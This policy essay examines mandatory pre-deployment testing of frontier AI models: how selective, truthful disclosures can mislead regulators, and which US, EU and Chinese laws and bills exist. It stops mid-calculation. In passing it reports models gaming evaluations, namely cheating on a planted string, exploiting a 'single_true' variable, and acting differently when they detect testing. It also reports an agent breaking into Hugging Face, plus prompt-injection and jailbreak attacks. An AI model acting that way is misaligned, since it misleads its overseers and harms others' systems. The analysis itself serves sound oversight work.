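# Mandatory pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models and the reliability of developers' safety disclosures

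## What is a safety disclosure, and why might a regulator doubt it?

Mandatory pre-deployment testing is regulation that forbids developers to release a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) model until it has undergone certain tests. The debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already test these models for dangers before release and publish a good deal of what they find. A safety disclosure is what a developer tells a regulator or the public about a model's dangerous capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.

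In most places the developer decides which tests to run, how to run them and which results to pass on. A regulator could instead commit in advance to a fixed set of tests for every frontier model and require developers to report every result. How much more the regulator would learn depends on what, if anything, is wrong with the disclosures it gets now.

### What developers test before release

Testing for dangerous capabilities means finding out whether a model could help someone do serious harm, so a high score is bad and "passing" means staying below a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied what was then the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, describes many such tests. In one, Astra answered 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly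 the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. In another test, OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without any hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack against a build that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had one against the official release.

Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody has told it to do harm. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark in which the model must retrieve a hidden string of text, and planted a second string in the test's surrounding infrastructure. A model that goes after the second string is cheating. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted string in 55.4% of these cases at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI warns that this result does not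 establish that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. One reason for caution is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, since this can change how it behaves. The problem seems to be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than Astra did.

Safeguards are measures to stop people or hostile text from making the model do harm, such as training it to refuse and adding filters that block dangerous exchanges. Testers check these safeguards by attacking the model. Gray Swan, a company that builds such attacks, tried 1,810 on Astra, each an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working on something else. Gray Swan estimated that an attacker given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0%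 of the time against Sol.

### What a system card contains

Developers publish most of these results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from weapons and cyberattacks to model welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. Most public data on model safety likewise comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

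A developer makes many small decisions when it tests its own model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, with tighter safeguards on Fable. For each test, Anthropic chose whether to examine the looser version, which better shows what the model can do, or the tighter one, which the general public gets, and it reported which one it used. It also interpreted the results. On a test of running political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. Both reasons are sensible, but Anthropic wanted to release the model and was also the judge of whether they were good enough.

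System cards are still more than advertising, because they include unfavourable findings. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Anthropic reports that it has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". These admissions are some evidence of candour, and a regulator should give them weight, but it can't tell from them whether the developer had something worse to admit.

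### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, describe an "information deficit" between industry and government. They list what developers could report, which is also roughly what governments lack: how the developer trained the model and what it plans to train next, who uses the model and for what, the results of internal and external safety tests, incidents and near misses, and times when the developer's own controls failed or weren't used. They point out that aviation regulators are allowed to inspect new aircraft technology and financial regulators have privileged access to new products. They argue that without similar access to AI, officials cannot assess a model's risks for themselves. Several of them did the work at Google DeepMind, so this account of the industry's advantage comes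 partly from the industry itself.

Besides lacking documents, a regulator may lack information that appears in test transcripts but not in scores. OpenAI used to give its models sets of five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target. It did not tell the models that exactly one protein in each set would bind. When its staff read the transcripts, they found that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a variable in the test environment whose name included the phrase "single_true". A regulator with only the percentages could not have discovered this. OpenAI disclosed the problem and is retiring the test.

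*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, starts from the same imbalance. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so California's law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. This arrangement works well if the problem with disclosures is that some claims are untrue, but less well if every claim is true and the problem is which claims the developer chose to make.

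### How a true report can mislead

A developer cannot report a danger it did not look for. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes several new tests of whether its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) make unwanted contact with one another. It adds that none of these tests covers contact between agents working for the same user in the same software, a behaviour its staff had noticed internally. If OpenAI had not mentioned this gap, the section would have looked complete.

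**A developer may leave out test results**, publishing only some of them or none. Such omissions are hard to document, but OpenAI points to a few of its own. It tested how well Astra can control its written reasoning on more than 13,000 tasks built from five older benchmarks, then published results for three of the five on the ground that they closely track the full suite. Six days after release, it removed a comparison plot from another section "to reduce confusion". In a milder case, the card claims that Astra is better aligned and then says that evaluation awareness limits the evidence, while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short version for the public, makes the same claim without that caveat. OpenAI may have a good reason for each of these choices, but the reader has to take it on trust.

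**Conditions chosen to suit.** The same model can get very different scores on the same test. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, and a refusal hides whatever the model knows. On a test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% with refusals counted as wrong answers and 90.00% with refusals counted as right ones. The threshold was 80%. Astra took three other biology tests for the same risk level, and the choice matters for the group as a whole:

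| Biology test | Threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra exceeds the threshold on two tests by one count and on three by the other. OpenAI published both columns, relied on the more cautious one and gave the model the stricter safeguards. A less scrupulous developer could have published only the column with the lower figures without misreporting any of them.

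A model's test results depend as much on the developer's effort to draw out its abilities as on the scoring. This effort, called elicitation, can involve better prompts, extra tools, a larger computing budget or further training. OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound because more elicitation might reveal greater capability. A developer that stops early can therefore get a more reassuring score on a test for a dangerous capability.

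A developer makes a false statement when it reports a result it did not get, whether deliberately or by mistake. OpenAI's first figures for Astra on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, came from a misconfigured run, and OpenAI corrected them 19 days after release. An auditor can catch such an error by reading the logs or rerunning the test, but could check every line of a selective report and find nothing wrong.

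### Four arrangements

A regulator can respond in several ways, which differ in who picks the tests and in what happens after a bad result.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tests | What the regulator sees | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary report | Developer | Whatever the developer shares | Developer decides |
| Duty to publish whatever the developer tested | Developer | Every result from the tests the developer ran | Developer decides, in public view |
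| Fixed battery | Regulator, in advance | Every result from every test on the list, under set conditions | Developer decides, in public view |
| Fixed battery with power to block release | Regulator, in advance | The same as for a fixed battery | Regulator can delay or stop the release |

A duty to publish all test results keeps developers from omitting some, provided someone can check that nothing is missing. Developers can still skip a test or run it half-heartedly, and the duty may even give them a reason to skip tests they expect to go badly. Requiring a fixed set of tests addresses all three problems, but only for the tests in that set.

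Real arrangements don't fit the table neatly. US federal testing is voluntary under an executive order of June 2026, while a bill in Congress would make release depend on a government review, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft with compulsory testing and a much narrower power to block releases, which the government could use only through a federal judge. A law can also include a power to stop a release without a fixed list of tests, or the reverse.

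The fixed battery depends on commitment, which means that the regulator announces a rule beforehand and keeps to it even when departing from it later would look better. Suppose the list has five tests. Four results are in and look fine, but the fifth will take another month and the developer has a launch date. Waiving the fifth test might do no harm in this one case. But once developers expect waivers, one that fears the fifth test has a reason to delay it, and the regulator can no longer tell an unlucky delay from a deliberate one. The regulator avoids having to make that judgment if it never waives a test.

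Committing to a fixed list of tests has a drawback, which the Astra card also illustrates. OpenAI is retiring two of its tests of biological design and has added three new ones. One of the old tests was the protein test with the telltale variable, and the other scored the model against the predictions of older software rather than laboratory measurements. Those are good reasons to drop a test, but a regulator that had committed to the old list would have had to keep using it until the next scheduled revision.

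### A numerical example

A small example shows how to work out how much one good result should change a regulator's opinion. All its numbers are invented.

In a simple example, a model is either safe or unsafe, and the regulator thinks the two equally likely before any testing. A safe model passes a given test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3, perhaps because the test misses the danger or the elicitation was weak. Nobody has chosen the test for its result, and the regulator sees the result whether the model passes or fails.

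Picture 1,000 such models, 500 of them safe and 500 unsafe.

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 450 | 150 | 600 | 0.75 |
| Fail | 50 | 350 | 400 | 0.125 |

Of the 600 that pass, 450 are safe, so a pass raises the probability of "safe" from 0.50 to 0.75. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

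P(safe, given a pass) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The likelihood ratio is a quicker way to get the same answer. It is the probability of a result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. For a pass, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it, so odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.75. For a failure, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and the probability that the model is safe drops from 0.5 to 0.125. A result with a ratio of 1 would not change the regulator's estimate, however impressive it looked.

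The ratio depends on both probabilities. Even if a developer truthfully reports that safe models nearly always pass its test, the regulator can't tell how strongly a pass indicates safety without knowing how often unsafe models pass too. That second probability is very hard to measure for real tests, because it would require a supply of models already known to be unsafe.

In the example, an unsafe model has a 0.3 chance of passing one particular test. The chance that its developer has a pass to report is higher if the developer can run several tests and show only the best result.

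## Who chooses the tests under current laws and bills?

Under most current laws, the developer chooses the tests. As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union sets a fixed list of dangerous-capability tests for frontier models. Several laws require developers to assess their models and disclose something about the results, and bills in Congress would require much more. China has the most prescriptive rules, but they mostly concern a different kind of danger.

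The table covers the laws and official programmes that already exist.

| Regime | Who picks the tests | Who runs them | What developers must report | After a bad result | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Developer, with any outsiders it hires | Its safety framework, a report with each new model, serious incidents | Developer follows its own framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
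| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | As in California | Much as in California | As in California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developer | As in California, with an outside audit of compliance | As in California | As in California | Enacted in 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer, using state-of-the-art methods | Developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own | Test documentation and serious incidents | AI Office can demand changes, restrict or recall the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
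| China, security assessment | Standard sets topics and pass marks; provider writes the questions | Provider or an assessor it hires | Assessment report to the internet regulator | Provider must fix the service before completing its filing | In force |
| US federal testing | Government and developer, by agreement | Government testers | Nothing compulsory | No set consequence | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Companies and their auditors | Companies and their auditors | Nothing legally binding | No set consequence | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

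### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it carried out under that framework and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

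This is a weak form of commitment, made by the developer instead of the regulator. If a developer has written a particular virology test into its framework, it can't quietly skip that test before a launch. But the developer wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that promises only to "evaluate biological risks" has committed itself to very little. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California faces as it implements the law. That level of detail determines how much freedom a developer keeps when the results start coming in.

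SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Courts will have to decide how broadly to read "misleading." It might cover a developer that published its biology scores only under the more flattering way of counting refusals, but it would be hard to extend to a test that the developer never ran and never promised to run.

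New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois went further in May 2026, when its House unanimously passed SB 315. The bill has the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws, plus third-party audits, according to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Governor JB Pritzker had said he would sign it, and by September Rep. Lori Trahan's office was counting Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The audits check whether a company complies with its own safety policies, so an auditor could confirm that a developer ran every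 test it promised but have no authority to assess whether those were the right tests. The law covers only the very largest developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which Transformer takes as a sign that they don't expect compliance to be onerous.

Two other California bills concern the people who do the checking. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have had AI auditors enrol with the state. Neither contained a list of tests. California's newest proposals are more forceful. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state unveiled plans for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

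### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Developers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and attack their own models to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

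"State of the art" rules out a token effort, at least on paper, but the developer still decides which tests meet the standard. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act adds some detail. Signing it is voluntary and gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also agree to make a serious effort at elicitation, to bring in independent evaluators except in certain cases, and to submit a report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules.

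European law roughly specifies which risks developers must evaluate but lets them choose the tests. Two developers could therefore both evaluate the risk of cyberattacks in good faith and produce results that nobody can compare.

The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on 2 August 2026, go well beyond those in the American state laws. It can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through the model's programming interface or source code.

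That power comes closer to letting a regulator choose the tests than any American law does. The AI Office can use it when a developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The tests are chosen for a particular case once there is some reason for doubt, whereas a fixed battery would apply to every covered model, including those that had raised no concern.

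### China

China's rules on generative AI require providers to carry out a security assessment before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The national cybersecurity standards committee set out the method in a technical document, TC260-003, in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025.

The 2024 document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, with a minimum number of questions for each. For the manual check, the assessor draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second.

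Of the existing arrangements, this is the closest in form to a fixed battery. The topics, sample sizes and pass marks are public in advance, and a provider can't drop a topic because of embarrassing results. But the provider writes the questions and can run the assessment itself. Two providers might both report 93% on question banks of very different difficulty, and a provider that wants a comfortable margin can write easier questions.

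The questions also serve a different purpose. The 31 risks mostly concern the text that a service shows to the public: political content, discrimination, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A model could do very well on all of them and still be able to break into a browser. The Chinese standard shows that a government can prescribe the form of a test for every provider and set a pass mark. It is much weaker evidence that a government can do the same for tests of dangerous capabilities, which need elicitation and not just a sample of ordinary answers.

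### What the US government does without a law

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for the federal government by agreement with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept to the voluntary approach. MeriTalk reports that it told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order also states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

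The accord that Trump and six companies signed in September is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House has since set up a Super Intelligence Force to deal with the companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its message to developers about reporting incidents: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

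The accord gained deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of a meeting with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. These deadlines are all for setting up oversight. The White House statement does not specify a test that the auditors must run or a result that would delay a release, so the companies and the auditors they pay still choose the tests.

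### Has voluntary testing become approval in practice?

Some observers think this account of the law leaves out the control the White House already has over model releases. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three new federal bills, including the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. They remark in passing that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Similarly, Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the White House "ultimately calls the shots on model release" through executive orders and export controls, and that a standing government veto is "already the status quo".

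The best evidence for this is what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, ten days after the executive order, the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton says the directive was not based on any systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) and had alerted administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had changed to make the model safe.

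The government can stop a model and has done so once, under powers that Congress did not write for this purpose. If officials can suspend a product days after launch, developers have reason to find out beforehand whether officials object. A company that routinely does this is seeking something like approval, whatever the executive order calls it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft law Anthropic circulated in October might make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. He therefore assumes that the government can already do so.

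"Approval in practice" still seems too strong. An approval system requires a decision on each model before release, but the suspension in the Fable case came after release. The text of the June order also counts against the claim, and Sexton himself complains that developers can withdraw from testing at any time. His views are consistent, because a developer can be free to refuse a test and still have no assurance that it can keep selling its product. The claim would be more convincing with an example of a developer that held back a finished model after the government objected.

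The episode also had little to do with testing itself. The decision depended on a phone call about a jailbreak, and Sexton doubts that a similar call about OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable, would have led to a similar order. Commitment is supposed to make such decisions predictable, but no developer could have worked out in May, from any published rule, which result would get its model suspended in June. An informal veto gives a government considerable power over developers, but the government learns little from their disclosures, because developers can't tell which facts will count against them and have every reason to be careful about what they volunteer.

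### The bills in Congress

Four federal proposals would turn some of this into law. All of them would let the government hold back a model, and they differ mainly in who would test it.

| Bill | Who would run the tests | Control over release | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model | Summary published 19 November |
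| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block them | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
| American AI Security Act | National Security Agency | Release generally waits until the developer has acted on the agency's recommendations | Introduced 10 November, in committee |

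The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original version in July. Obernolte's office summarised it as duties that grow with the size of the developer, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess developers. If an assessor found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

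The July bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier draft from June left out the words "single incident", which appear in the state laws. With those words included, a model that helped a thousand criminals do $2 million of damage each in separate incidents would contribute to $2 billion of harm without meeting the bill's definition.

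Sexton finds a larger gap in the July version, which didn't require anyone, in government or outside it, to decide before launch whether a model should be released. Release was the default, and the emergency power could be used only if an assessor raised the alarm.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version of the bill on 19 November. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. The revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors. The July bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Under the revision, the federal rules would serve as a minimum and stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026),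 which noted on 26 November that the bill text had yet to appear. A state could therefore still require its own set of tests. Transformer had already listed mandatory third-party evaluations among the next steps under discussion for state laws.

Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the new proposals. Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released it as a discussion draft, and Maloy's support makes it the only one of the three Commerce Department bills with a Republican backer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The tests before internal use would be new, and they matter because an agent can do damage from inside the laboratory long before any customer sees it. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders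 almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months, which is a drawback because developers now release new frontier models every few months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law under which private organisations do the verification. As Hashim and colleagues describe them in their comparison, neither the Act nor its two rivals specifies what the tests would contain. All three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish the system of evaluations. That regulator could publish a fixed set of tests or negotiate a different set with each developer. A developer might therefore need the government's permission to release a model and still have a large say in the evidence behind that decision.

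The American AI Security Act, from Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, takes a narrower approach. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) their models, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review period would be 30 days, according to MeriTalk, and the agency could extend it by another 30. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could deploy the model without a completed review. Gottheimer argues that a government agency should do the work because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances.

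Hashim considers Anthropic's draft, which requires tests and relies on a federal judge to block a release, weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The company's position then seems to have changed. On 30 November, about six weeks after the draft leaked, its chief executive Dario Amodei published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists his other proposals, including evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

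The AI Kill Switch Act, from Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, covers emergency shutdowns rather than tests. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. The bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast notes that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it.

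### The arguments for and against a mandate

The simplest argument for compulsory testing is that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme when the government most needs it to stay. Sexton acknowledges that most developers cooperate today, but argues that nobody would accept voluntary testing for cars, medicines or nuclear power. He adds that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for systematic testing, and wants at least $100 million a year.

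In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff describes a collective action problem in which a company that slows down for safety falls behind those that don't, so even well-meaning companies find it hard to keep their promises. If he is right, a mandate could suit the companies too, because each could take the time to test properly without losing ground. Amodei's proposals fit that reading, but they also fit a more cynical one, in which a leading company welcomes rules that it can afford more easily than its rivals.

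Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, gives a more technical reason in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). As models become more powerful, she says, they become harder to oversee, and it is harder to understand why they act as they do. This is a good reason to want more testing, but less clearly a reason to write specific tests into law, since methods that work on today's models may fail on the next ones.

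The case for voluntary testing rests partly on speed and legal authority. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), written in May when the White House was considering a review system, questioned whether any existing law would let the president order developers to submit their models. CAISI could test volunteers' models immediately. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could then fund work to help state and local governments, companies and others protect themselves before the models are released. Developers would have a reason to take part, since doing so would help them avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter rules later.

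This argument works well when the purpose of testing is to give a warning. If a new model can find security flaws in widely used software, the government mainly wants to know early enough for people to fix them. The developer has little to lose by giving that warning, and the test needs no pass mark. The argument is much weaker when the purpose is to decide whether to release the model at all. A developer that suspects a bad result then has a motive not to volunteer, so the volunteers will tend to be the companies with the least to hide.

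Opponents of a mandate also worry about delay and political abuse, and even its supporters share these worries. Sexton notes that government agencies can take years to make decisions, while developers release models every few months. A president with formal power over releases could also use it against a company he dislikes. Sexton treats the Fable directive as an early sign of such abuse and concludes that a predictable statute would be safer than improvisation. But a statute could also make abuse easier by giving it a stronger legal basis. Much would depend on whether officials had to base a refusal on published tests and thresholds, which a developer could cite in court.

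Trump objects to strong AI regulation in general. AP reports that he has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and considers the industry vital to global competition and the stock market. When several AI executives called for a slower pace in September, he replied that strong regulation would drive their companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

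The November elections have improved the prospects for a mandate, though perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could now return as chair of the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for federal standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). But overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

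## What can be inferred from results the developer chose to report?

A regulator can learn something from what a developer leaves out of its report. If a company publishes its model's scores for hacking and persuasion but not for virology, the regulator has reason to ask about virology. Economists call a stronger version of this argument unravelling. Readers treat silence as bad news, so every developer except the worst discloses voluntarily. If this were true of frontier models, a regulator would hardly need to require a fixed set of tests.

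### Why silence should be bad news

The argument goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Milgrom writes mostly about a salesman and a buyer, but he also has regulated firms and their regulators in mind.

Suppose that models come in four levels of safety, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the regulator thinks the levels are equally likely. Each developer knows its model's level and can prove it for free. It can stay silent but can't lie, and it wants the regulator's estimate of that level to be as high as possible.

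If every developer stayed silent, the regulator could only guess the average, 2.5. Developers at levels 3 and 4 would do better by publishing, so they publish. Only levels 1 and 2 then stay silent, so the regulator lowers its estimate of a silent developer to 1.5. Now the developer at level 2 does better by publishing too.

| Levels still silent | Estimate of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
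|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The developers don't have to go through these rounds in real time, because each of them can work out where the reasoning ends.

Milgrom's general proof is shorter. A developer can always publish everything, so it will withhold results only if the regulator's estimate is then at least as high as the truth. A regulator that reasons correctly is right on average, so it can overestimate some developers only if it underestimates others. But any underestimated developer would publish everything, so no underestimates remain. There can therefore be no overestimates either, and the regulator learns the truth about every developer.

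The same reasoning applies to vague statements. When a salesman claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer may conclude that it does not exceed the standard by much. If a developer says only that "the model stayed below our threshold", a regulator could likewise assume, until the developer publishes the score, that it was just below the threshold.

Unravelling requires that developers cannot fake results, that disclosure costs them nothing and that the reader is sceptical of silence. It must also be common knowledge that the developer has the result, meaning that the regulator knows the developer has it, the developer knows that the regulator knows, and so on. Each of these conditions can fail for frontier models.

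The inference fails most simply when developers fake their scores. If they could do so without risk, all of them would claim level 4, and the regulator would have to return to its guess of 2.5. Milgrom mentions product demonstrations and truth-in-advertising laws as ways to keep a salesman honest. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk serves a similar purpose for AI. Weak elicitation is harder to rule out, because it can make a level 2 model look like a level 4 even though the score is genuine and the developer can prove it.

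### When the regulator doesn't know whether a result exists

Milgrom points out that his basic model makes the extreme assumption that the reader can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." No AI regulator can verify that, so when a developer publishes nothing about virology, the regulator can't tell whether it got a terrible score or never ran the test.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling breaks down when the reader is unsure what the other side knows. The paper's opening example is Alberto Gonzales, the former US attorney general, whose motives as a witness were still unclear some ten years later. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when publishing it would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. If investors can't be sure that a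 manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can stay silent and be taken for one who has none. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea further.

How much a developer hides is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. With probability q, the developer has a test result that reveals this number. If it has no result, it must stay silent and can't prove that it has none. If it has a result, it publishes any number above some cut-off t and hides any number below.

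The regulator therefore hears nothing from two kinds of developer:

- Those without a result, who make up a share 1 − q of all developers and have an average quality of 1/2.
- Those hiding a result below t, who make up a share qt and have an average quality of t/2.

The regulator's best estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

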